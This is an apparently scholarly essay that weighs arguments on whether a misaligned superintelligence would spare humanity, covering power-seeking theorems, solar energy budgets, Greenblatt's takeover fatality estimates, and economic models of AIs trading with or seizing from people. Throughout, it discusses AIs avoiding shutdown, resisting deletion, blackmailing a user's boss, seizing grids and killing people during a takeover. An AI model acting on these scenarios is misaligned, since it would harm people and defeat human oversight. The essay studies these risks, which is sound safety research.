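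In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two camps. He thinks Turner's theorems and the regional model rest on assumptions too specific to show that power is useful across a wide range of goals and situations. He therefore uses a more general framework, where an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent always chooses the branch with the highest expected utility, but Tarsney assumes nothing about which outcomes it prefers.

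Within this framework, he finds some truth in the claim that most goals favour power. But he also proves that we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more of it. For example, an agent might have to choose between these options:

- It can bring about whichever it likes of two particular outcomes, A and B.
- It has a 60 percent chance of being able to bring about any outcome at all. Otherwise, it gets the outcome it likes least.

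If an agent's favourite outcome has a utility of 1 and its least favourite has a utility of 0, the gamble is worth 0.6 to any agent. An agent that likes A best should choose the first option, which is worth 1 to it. An agent that likes C best and puts little value on A and B should take the gamble. We can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

An agent's choice becomes easier to predict as the amount of power it could gain approaches the maximum. If the gamble succeeds with probability 0.99, it is worth 0.99 to every agent, so only an agent that could already get more than 99 percent of the best possible result would turn it down. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence is far more likely to have such a chance than today's AI systems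 are.

One exception that matters for the peace argument is an agent that cares about how it gets what it wants. If its favourite outcome is a world in which nobody ever seized control, it can't reach that outcome by seizing control, so even a takeover that is almost certain to succeed gives it less than absolute power. An agent that did gain absolute power could still leave people alone if it preferred to. Tarsney defends only one premise of the case for catastrophe and says he is unsure how much weight the whole case deserves.

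### Heylighen's objection from computation

All these theorems assume an agent that can find its best plan. Heylighen argues that no physical machine could do so in the real world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves per turn, so a game of 60 turns has about 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and he notes that chess is far simpler than life. Even a chatbot with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers.

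An intelligent system has to ignore nearly everything that could happen and concentrate on what is relevant. Researchers call the difficulty of doing this the frame problem. Animals have many values, such as hunger and fear, that direct their attention. Heylighen thinks a machine with a single goal would lack this help. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and every human being, every way of dealing with each, and every way these measures could interfere with one another. He concludes that it would never finish, and that this rules out instrumental convergence.

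Heylighen is right that no machine can check every possibility, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that literal maximisation is intractable. But a machine can remove one obstacle without removing them all, just as a farmer can put up a fence without listing everything that might harm her crops.

Chess also suggests a reply to Heylighen. Computers beat every human player without searching all 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Traditional chess programs look some moves ahead, then estimate how good the position is, partly by counting the pieces and checking how freely they can move. So a program that can't calculate all the way to checkmate collects resources and keeps its options open. A limited planner in the real world might have even more reason than an ideal one to gather things with many uses, because it can't work out in advance which of them it will need.

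Heylighen has a better argument about language models. They produce steps that seem plausible given what people have written, which reflects people's values, rather than searching through every plan for the one with the highest score. If someone asked such a model to design a paperclip factory, he says, it would never propose human flesh as a raw material. Yet he admits that a model trying to save its user's job might find incriminating evidence and blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on guardrails to prevent this. A model can therefore learn human values and still take a harmful step towards a harmless goal. How often that happens depends on how developers train it.

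### Which goals does training produce?

If most possible goals lead to taking resources, an AI whose goal was picked at random would probably take resources. The same may not be true of an AI whose goal was chosen deliberately. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, for example, but almost every book in a library is readable because its author chose the letters.

When Turner and colleagues say "most" reward functions, they give equal weight to every way of swapping rewards between states. They acknowledge that some of the resulting reward functions may be more likely than others. AI designers usually try to specify a good one, but Turner and colleagues warn that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that they need a separate argument for this difficulty. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her.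 Three of the four options are wrong, but that gives us no reason to expect a decent person to choose one of them.

It is also unclear how a reward function relates to the goal of the system it trains. The system may end up pursuing something else, or nothing consistent at all. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggested that different reward settings would give an agent different internal goals, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that seek power. They introduced this idea with the words "Here is some speculation", in a passage that Thorstad quotes.

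In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar analyzed a case closer to real training. According to Clark, they considered only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argued that an agent with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is purely theoretical and assumes that training gives the agent one of these goals.

The robot at the fork shows why training might not solve the problem. Suppose its developers trained it to value the library at 0.9 and the workshop at 0.5, but never included the off state in its training. It would behave the same way in training whatever value it gave to being off. If that value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the robot will prefer the library to being off in 90 percent of cases. The calculation no longer applies if the developers include shutdown in training and reward the robot for accepting it,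 although there may be other situations they didn't think of.

The results for ideal agents depend on fewer assumptions than the phrase "most possible goals" suggests. An agent that gives no weight to humans and can always use more resources will take humans' resources whenever it gains more than it uses up in taking them, even if it has never competed with anyone. Whether a trained superintelligence would be such an agent depends on what its developers rewarded and which situations they left out of training.

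## Is there enough in the solar system for both?

Defenders of the peace argument can reply that a superintelligence would gain almost nothing by taking what humans have. People fight over farmland, fresh water and places with a bearable climate, whereas a machine needs silicon, metal and energy, and space holds far more of these than Earth does.

Zeljko Svedic made such a case in his essay "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias". World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015) criticises the essay and summarises its view: an advanced intellect wouldn't bother with humans, because its goals would probably take it deep into the Arctic and then to the stars. The Arctic is a sensible place for a machine to start, since cold air makes computers easier to cool and few people live there.

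According to the reply, Svedic's ideas are interesting but flawed, and stories about superintelligence treat the machine as an entity on its own, leaving out the people who design and build it. Those people also decide where the machine starts. They would probably put it in a data centre near a large power supply and give it work there, so it would start out among humans even if it later had reasons to leave.

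### The energy budget

Energy is the easiest of the machine's needs to count. The Sun radiates about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. By the time this light has travelled the distance d to Earth, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the light is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ / 2.99 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

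or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. That comes to about 174,000 terawatts (TW), where a terawatt is a trillion watts.

Humans use very little of the solar system's energy. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's figure of 655 exajoules for world energy use in 2025, which works out to an average of 20.8 TW. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, estimates that a human body uses 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 0.8 TW. Growing their food takes more, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them. If they store 1 percent, feeding everyone takes 80 TW of sunlight.

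| | Power (TW) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All human energy use, 2025 | 20.8 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.83 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |

Steady growth closes even these large gaps quickly. Energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth after log₂(174,000 / 20.8) ≈ 13 doublings, and the Sun's whole output after log₂(3.83 × 10¹⁴ / 20.8) ≈ 44 doublings.

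How long that takes depends on the growth rate. According to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, world energy demand grew by 1.3 percent in 2025. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity demand from data centres grew by 17 percent. Machines that built their own factories and power stations might grow much faster than either.

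| Yearly growth in energy use | Doubling time | Years to equal Earth's sunlight | Years to equal the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 54 years | 700 | 2,400 |
| 17% | 4.4 years | 58 | 195 |
| 100% | 1 year | 13 | 44 |

A machine economy that doubled its energy use every year would go from using as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun to using the Sun's entire output in 31 years. There is therefore plenty for both only if the superintelligence stops growing at some point or is willing to leave a little for humans.

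### Before the machine can leave Earth

A superintelligence couldn't use the sunlight near Mercury until it could get there. At first it would depend on chips, power stations and building sites on Earth, and people already own and use most of the good ones. Its data centres would draw on the same grids as homes and hospitals.

A superintelligence that wanted another gigawatt could build a solar farm in the desert, which might take two years, or divert a city's electricity the same night. If it were in a hurry, it might well take the city's supply, however much energy there was in space.

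The machine would also need people during this period to run the mines, repair the grid and make the chips, and they could still cut its power. Cooperating with them might therefore be the quickest way for it to grow. This would protect people only until robots could do the same jobs.

### Heat and lost sunlight

A growing machine economy could also harm people as a side effect, even if it wanted nothing that belonged to them. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, or 122,000 TW, and radiates the same amount back into space. The radiated heat rises with the fourth power of the temperature, measured from absolute zero. If machines add a fraction x to the heat that Earth has to get rid of, its temperature goes up by a factor of (1 + x)^¼. Earth radiates to space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin,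 which gives:

| Extra heat, compared with absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's energy use | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 0.6 °C |
| 10% | 9.2 | 6 °C |
| 100% | 12.5 | 48 °C |

The calculation leaves out melting ice, extra water vapour and other feedbacks, most of which would add to the warming. It applies to power from sources such as nuclear reactors. Solar panels on the ground take up land but add much less heat, because most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. With reactors, the climate would become dangerous after about nine doublings, long before the machines used as much energy as Earth gets from the Sun.

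Machines in space would not heat Earth this way, but they could block its light. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures everything it emits. A complete one between the Sun and Earth would cut off Earth's sunlight and kill its plants. To prevent this, the builders would have to leave a gap for the 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

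### Yudkowsky's $77

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply to people who want AI developed as fast as possible, and who often say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares the gap in the Dyson sphere to a gift of $77 from Bernard Arnault, which would be the same share of Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

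If Arnault spent $77 on a biscuit, he would do it because he wanted the biscuit, and his wealth would have little to do with it. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make fewer than three billion of them, so he would be very unlikely to buy any particular thing. Likewise, a machine with a use for energy is slightly worse off if it leaves a gap in its solar collectors, and it has no reason to leave the gap where sunlight would reach Earth unless something on Earth matters to it.

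Yudkowsky also argues that the size of the solar system would hardly matter if the machine cared about people. The 0.8 TW that human bodies need is less than a 200,000th of the sunlight falling on Earth, so a caring machine could keep everyone alive without resources from the rest of the solar system.

His argument assumes that some superintelligence would want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. His first reason is that a company whose AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody would call that a failure and build another one. He also points to Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn without any emotion. A version that gave away pawns once a win was certain would be harder to build, because programmers would have to add something to the search for winning moves.

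The commercial reason makes a convincing case that AIs will be persistent, but a weaker one that their goals will be large in scale. Stockfish tries to control the whole board because its goal concerns the whole board, but an AI that works tirelessly on a company's accounts may have no preferences about the far side of the Sun. Yudkowsky replies that modest behaviour doesn't show that an AI lacks such preferences. Nobody knows what a man who shows no wish to rule the universe would do if he could, because he has never had the chance.

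### Soares on indifference

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, applies the reasoning from his model with Benson-Tilsen to Earth's living matter. An AI completely indifferent to people would burn the forests if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them, even if it already had the Sun.

But the gain changes greatly over time. At Benson-Tilsen and Soares's estimate of 100 million joules per square metre, the living matter on Earth's 150 trillion square metres of land holds 1.5 × 10²² joules, enough to supply humanity's present energy use for 23 years. The Sun gives off that much in 40 millionths of a second. Forests might therefore be well worth burning for a machine confined to Earth, but they would add almost nothing to the energy supply of one with a Dyson sphere.

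Soares thinks a superintelligence would still burn them. More energy early on could mean faster progress, and he points out that faster probes would reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

Soares expects a superintelligence to find it easier to take humans apart than to monitor them closely enough to stop them from secretly building a rival. A commenter under the post disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards per person would use little compared with what a human body already uses. Three 100-watt guards per person would need 2.4 TW in total, over a tenth of humanity's current energy use, so a machine still confined to Earth might consider that too much. For a machine with access to the whole Sun, it would be about 6 parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

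### The argument from slight care

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that the question needs numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He estimated that keeping Earth habitable would delay a powerful AI by closer to a month than a year. He thought burning the biosphere or removing a threat from humans would matter even less to the AI than that delay.

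Waiting a month loses the AI so little because the universe changes slowly. Suppose everything the AI could ever reach goes out of reach at a steady rate over 10 billion years. Waiting a year then loses it one part in 10 billion, and waiting a month one part in 120 billion.

Christiano argued that when sparing people takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against them will outweigh the value of those resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. He thinks most human societies would pay much more than that for things such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, or showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with similarly messy preferences might well care about people that much.

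Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, develops this argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025). He agrees that AIs with no reason to keep people alive would kill them all, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks a very weak reason would be enough to prevent that, and he estimates what different kinds of survival would cost:

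- Scanning people's brains and running them as software might cost around a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources.
- Moving people into shelters would probably delay its expansion by less than a month.
- Leaving Earth itself intact, and building in space instead, would probably delay it by less than a year, and still cost under a billionth.

A superintelligence that didn't care about people might still have an outside reason to spare them. Greenblatt suggests that aliens it met later might reward it for having done so. He also thinks it might cooperate with distant civilisations it could never contact, if each side could work out what the other would do. Such deals came to account for somewhat more than half of his hope that AIs would have a reason to keep people alive.

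The size of the solar system matters to this argument, because if a machine would give up a billionth of its resources for humans, their survival depends on whether a billionth is enough. But Yudkowsky is right that a big solar system gives an indifferent machine no reason to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

### What does it mean to care slightly?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought he had confused caring slightly about something with spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of her fruit money on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and the AI might have better uses for it.

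The disagreement is about how the AI values additional resources. Let R be all the resources it could have, f the fraction of R it loses by sparing humans, and k the value it puts on their survival.

If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, sparing humans means giving up f × R, where R is the total resources within its reach and f is the fraction it loses by sparing them. It spares humans only if k, the value it places on humanity, is greater than f × R. With a billion galaxies in reach and f equal to one billionth, it would have to value humanity more than a galaxy. A larger universe makes people less safe from such an AI, because the AI loses more galaxies for every month it waits.

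If instead each doubling of its resources adds the same amount of value, the value of R is ln R. The loss is then ln R − ln(R(1 − f)), which is almost exactly f. Now k only has to be greater than one billionth, however many galaxies there are.

Greenblatt answered that he defines slight care as being willing to give up a small fraction of what one has, and that human motives often work this way. Even fairly utilitarian people, he said, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A second commenter called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect an advanced mind to reason like that, because ignoring such large amounts would weaken many of its other abilities. Greenblatt said only that such preferences were plausible, and nobody has shown which kind of preferences training would produce.

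Soares instead objected that any weak preference about humans would probably become distorted, so the AI's favourite version of humanity would not be the people now alive. A third commenter compared this to satisfying a wish for a pet with a plush toy.

Soares and Christiano had argued about the same problem earlier in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024). Soares said he might spend $5 to give all fish what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise want to improve humans in ways they would find as bad as death. Christiano replied that ordinary people try something else when they find that the recipients hate their help. By the end, Soares was somewhat more willing to believe that an AI would alter existing people instead of killing them.

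### When a small cost becomes large

Greenblatt lists several cases in which slight care would fail, and the first is impatience. An AI loses almost nothing from a month's delay only if it values the distant future almost as much as the present. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, like the machine that built a solar farm, would lose 1 − 0.95^(1/12), or about 0.4 percent, by delaying everything for a month, which is more than 4 million times as much as a billionth. Even with a factor of 0.9999, it would lose about 8 parts in a million. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and would be more willing to make deals with people.

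Even a patient AI gives up more by pausing to protect humans if it has competitors. Suppose ten AIs each control a tenth of all industry, and each can double its production capacity in a month. If one of them stops for a month to move people into shelters, the other nine will have 18 units of capacity to its 1. Its share falls from 10 percent to 5.3 percent, and it never recovers if they all grow at the same rate afterwards. It would have to care about humans enough to give up almost half of what it could have had. The ten could agree to stop together, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

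Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A lead of a few days adds almost nothing to the total resources AIs can eventually use, but it can decide which AI gets them. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doesn't think long fights over resources are likely.

An AI might also fail to spare people through neglect. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

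### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt tried to quantify all of this. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, so his figures don't measure how likely that is. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

| Outcome, given an AI takeover | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| They have such a motive and it is enough | about 70% |
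| Industrial growth kills a large share of people | 25% |
| Industrial growth kills everyone | 15% |
| AIs that actively want people dead kill everyone | 4% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, if industrial growth doesn't | 5% |
| Everyone dies, from any cause | about 25% |

In the 75 percent of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half. This averages over outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to extinction. He also counts some changes to people's minds as deaths, if those people would consider the changes as bad as dying. Survivors would live in a world that AIs controlled.

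After further discussion in the comments, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent, and left his estimate for something like extinction at about 25 percent.

A reader on Redwood's blog accepted the form of the argument but gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care even a little. The reader thought so much would have to go right for an AI to care about humans for their own sake that such an AI probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a serious problem for the 85 percent figure, since Greenblatt's estimates apply only to AIs that have already defied their developers. But his figure includes outside reasons as well as care, and a developer might instil a weak concern for people in an AI without making it obedient.

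Soares was sceptical about outside reasons for AIs to preserve people. He considered the idea that AIs would preserve people to sell them to aliens a narrow and specific prediction, and said that most versions of it would involve something people would call death.

Several commenters thought Greenblatt had underestimated deaths during the takeover itself. An AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and one commenter expected it to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt replied that human coups are usually less bloody than people expect, because killing provokes resistance, and that an AI might do better to build up its power gradually. Another commenter objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want a population to rule.

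Abundant energy in space would have little effect on whether an AI fighting for control of Earth spared its human opponents, because the AI could not yet use that energy. The danger people posed to it would matter more. An AI far ahead of humanity could safely leave its opponents alive, but one only slightly ahead might not take the risk.

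## Would it gain more from trading with humans than from taking what they have?

A superintelligence that wants resources and is indifferent to humans might still leave them alone if it gained more from peace than from taking what they have. People who accept instrumental convergence can defend the peace argument this way, but they need to show that the superintelligence would gain more from living, working humans than from the land and energy those humans use.

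### Comparative advantage

Economists have known since David Ricardo's work in the early nineteenth century that a machine that did everything better than humans could still gain from trading with them. Yudkowsky explains why with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each of which wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
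| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it spends on one hotdog, while Sylvania could make 1.5 in the time it spends on one. Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog, so economists say it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs. If Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and trades 15 of them for 30 buns, both countries get what they want with less work.

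The calculation compares trade with no trade, and leaves out taking resources by force. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If Freedonia's army could easily seize Sylvania's fields, and having them would save five hours, Freedonia would gain more by invading.

### When workers cost more than they produce

Yudkowsky's main objection is that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. When cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, and presumably had a comparative advantage at some job. People sent them to glue factories anyway, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live. Comparative advantage also didn't guarantee that Europeans would gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land, since the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the labour of the people living on it.

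By the earlier estimate, feeding 8 billion people takes 80 TW of sunlight, or 10,000 watts per person. Solar panels that turn 20 percent of sunlight into electricity would get 2,000 watts from the land that feeds one person, or 48 kilowatt-hours a day. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth $4.80, so a human worker would have to produce roughly that much value a day for a superintelligence to gain as much from trade as from taking the land.

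The average worker today produces far more than $4.80 a day, so an AI that needed human labour would lose by covering the farms with panels. But if a robot running on 500 watts could do the same work, the AI would have 1,500 watts left over, which would eventually pay for building the robot and the panels.

### Does the AI run short of energy or of chips?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that human labour might stay valuable to AIs long after AIs surpass humans at every task. They think this depends on what the AI runs short of. An AI can copy itself, so it needn't run short of time, but every copy needs chips and electricity.

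They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, steering a repair robot takes computing time away from finding primes. People can repair servers without using any of its chips, so the AI might offer them something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine, in return for repairs. If it is short of energy, people use energy that it needs. It would then do its own repairs, seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

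Salib and Goldstein expect greater capability to favor trade, because a very capable AI could build fusion reactors to end its energy shortage and would then be short of chips instead. But an AI that is short of chips also has a reason to build chip factories, perhaps on land that people use. The repair example is also weaker if a cheap old processor can steer the robot, because the AI then gives up no primes by doing its own repairs.

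Even if human labour became worthless, an AI might buy people's property rather than fight over it, since fighting would destroy some of it. Salib and Goldstein point out that this reason not to fight lasts only until the sales are complete.

### Sanctions and rival AIs

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts most of what pessimists assume. His hypothetical superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare, wants resources and is stronger than humans. It makes paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson first assumes that humans can still punish it, then weakens their position step by step.

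The machine does best if it steals the zinc and gets away with it, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and humans punish it. It therefore buys the zinc when it expects punishment. But humans will punish a theft only if tolerating it would hurt them more than punishing it. Suppose a theft does humans 5 units of harm. If punishing the machine would do them 3 units of harm, they will punish it, so the machine buys the zinc. If punishing it would do them 8, they won't, so the machine steals. A machine might therefore take a little at a time, keeping each theft too small to be worth punishing.

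Thompson next considers a machine that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people will move some of their production into a rival's territory and its income will fall, so it has a reason to take only part of the zinc. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", because the machines compete for people by robbing them less.

Moving helps people only if some rival would take less and the rivals don't agree to take everything. It also protects only what people can take with them. A miner can leave with her skills and some of her equipment, but a farmer has to leave her field behind, and a machine that would use the field for solar panels loses nothing when she goes.

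### A single dominant AI

Thompson then supposes the machine has no rivals, so humans can neither punish it nor escape from it. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why dictators don't take everything. A bandit who passes through a village once may take everything, but a dictator who expects to stay leaves the villagers enough to plant next year's crop, because he will take a share of that too.

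Let S be what the machine gets if it seizes everything at once, s its income in each later period after a seizure, and T the amount it could instead collect in tax every period. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side of the condition is the income the machine would lose later by seizing, discounted by one period, and the right side is what it gives up today by taxing instead. The same condition applies when people can flee to a rival, with s as the income from those who stay.

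Thompson gives no numbers, but suppose S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1. The machine taxes if its discount factor, δ, is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and seizing is worth 19.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by building them to care only about the near future. Such AIs might be less inclined to seek power, but a powerful one would have more reason to take everything at once.

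Survival under this arrangement could be grim. Thompson calls the machine a rational autocrat and says it might also be a rational slave-owner, which would provide food, healthcare and education if they increased what it could extract from people. By the same reasoning, it would have no motive to feed people who will never produce anything.

### What if the AI can use the land better itself?

Thompson assumes that T is greater than s, so the machine earns more each period by taxing people than it would after robbing them. He reasons that people who have lost everything have less incentive to produce, and perhaps less ability. That makes sense if the machine's later income has to come from those same people, but a machine that had seized their land and power stations could use them itself.

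Thompson doesn't consider a machine that does this better than humans. His formula can test the assumption, although the result is not his. If S = 10 and T = 4 as before, but s = 6, the condition becomes 4δ ≥ 6, so δ would have to be at least 1.5. A discount factor is always below 1, so the machine would not prefer taxing, however patient it is.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of seizing if s = 1 | Value of seizing if s = 6 |
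|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 604 |

When s is 6, a more patient machine has more to gain from seizing instead of taxing. The gain is 8 with a discount factor of 0.5 and 204 with a factor of 0.99. Patience also becomes a weaker protection for humans as s rises towards T. To prefer taxing, the machine needs a discount factor of at least 0.86 when s is 3, and at least 0.98 when s is 3.9.

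Whether T or s is larger depends on how much a worker produces and what it takes to keep her alive, the comparison Yudkowsky raises. While a superintelligence still depends on human workers, T could easily be larger, since a seizure would stop production. Once robots can replace those workers using less land and energy, s is likely to be larger. Thompson's result is therefore more reassuring about a superintelligence's early years than about the years after it has built its own industry.

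### Paying in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, a powerful superintelligence has only one opportunity to take from humans, perhaps because many others have an equally weak claim to the same resources, such as zinc. It therefore has no reason to preserve what humans could produce in the future. Thompson adapts an economic model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, in which people protected themselves by having little worth stealing.

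Here humans mine only as much zinc as they need to live. The machine can steal this small amount, ignore them and do other work, or pay now for zinc they will mine later. Let E be the value of the later zinc to the machine, I the value of its other work, and β its discount factor for the wait. It pays in advance if βE is at least I. If E is 10 and I is 8, it pays as long as β is at least 0.8. Otherwise it ignores the humans, who stay poor but survive.

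The strategy works because nobody can steal zinc that miners haven't yet dug up, but a machine that can do its own mining could take the ore from the ground without waiting for anyone. People also can't withhold the land they live on. Thompson doesn't give this machine the option of forcing people to work, although he discusses slavery elsewhere.

He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the machine is impatient and humans can neither punish it nor leave. But the case with s = 6 shows that a patient machine could lead to the same outcome. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that has no use for what people own but harms them through pollution. He suggests they could bribe it to pollute less, but it would be difficult to find something it wanted.

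### An AI that can't trust its helpers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) gives a different reason why a paperclip machine might stick to trade. He imagines a "jungle" economy in which the strong take whatever they want from the weak, and the machine starts with no power. He assumes that the machine can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power.

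Such a helper would be stronger than the machine that switched it on. It would use everything it seized to gain more power, leaving the machine with no resources and no paperclips. The machine therefore has the same trouble controlling its helper that people have controlling the machine, since in each case the AI is stronger and has a different goal. Gans proves that, under his assumptions, the machine leaves the helper switched off. It can safely use AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power to take its resources. It must get any other resources through voluntary trade, so people are no worse off.

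If an AI can't control a second AI, it has a reason not to build it. This partly answers the worry that an AI with modest aims might build a more ambitious one to do its work.

In Gans's proof, the helper is certain to betray the machine, and the result depends heavily on that certainty. Suppose the machine could make 100 paperclips through trade, 10,000 with the resources a loyal helper would seize, and none if the helper were disloyal. Switching the helper on would then produce more paperclips on average if the chance of loyalty were above 1 percent.

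Gans considers whether the machine could make its helper loyal by giving it the goal of handing over resources. He replies that the helper could never be quite sure it had finished, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more. He leaves open the possibility that a machine might become more powerful itself while keeping its original goal. It could then take everything without a helper. Copying might achieve much the same, since a copy that also had the goal of making paperclips would have no reason to betray the original over them. The proof covers only the AIs that other AIs would switch on, so a company or an army could still build a power-seeking AI directly.

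### Cooperation between species

Nature offers many examples of powerful species that leave weaker ones alone. Ethiopian wolves could eat young gelada monkeys but leave them alone, and the monkeys let the wolves wander close by. This is probably because the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys and help keep other predators away from them. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both sides mutualism. People could probably wipe out honeybees but keep them because they pollinate crops. People mostly avoid jellyfish and rarely think about plankton.

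Some people conclude that a superintelligence would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because most pairs of species treat each other in one of these ways. They accept that a superintelligence could destroy humans more easily than any earlier rival could. But it could also avoid humans or work with them more easily, so they see no reason why its greater ability should change the odds of conflict.

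Making everything easier can make taking the better choice, though, because what is taken keeps its full value. Suppose a field is worth 10 units to the stronger side, and taking it would use 12 units of effort while avoiding it would use 1. Taking the field loses 2 and avoiding it loses 1, so the stronger side stays away. If both require a tenth of the effort, taking the field gains 8.8 and avoiding it loses 0.1.

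Counting pairs of species is also misleading. Plankton are safe from farmers because nobody wants to farm the open ocean. Humans live on the land and use the power grids that an AI would need first, so they are more like animals that lived where people wanted to farm. Many of those animals lost their habitat to people who had nothing against them. Bees have done better because they pollinate crops, which would be expensive to do any other way. A cheap pollinating robot would remove that protection, although some people would still keep bees because they like them.

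Humans have an advantage over most species because they could talk to a superintelligence. If people could talk to ants, they might hire them to inspect pipes. Communication makes a bargain possible, but each side must still have something the other wants.

### Property rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein want to make such bargains enforceable. They focus mainly on AIs of moderate power, which could do humans great harm but might also lose a war. An AI is property under current law, so its owner can delete or retrain it at will. An AI with its own goals therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first.

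They represent this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A treaty against attacking wouldn't solve the problem, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it and nobody to sue. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't reassure an AI, since people could take it away later. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and either side could sue if the other cheated.

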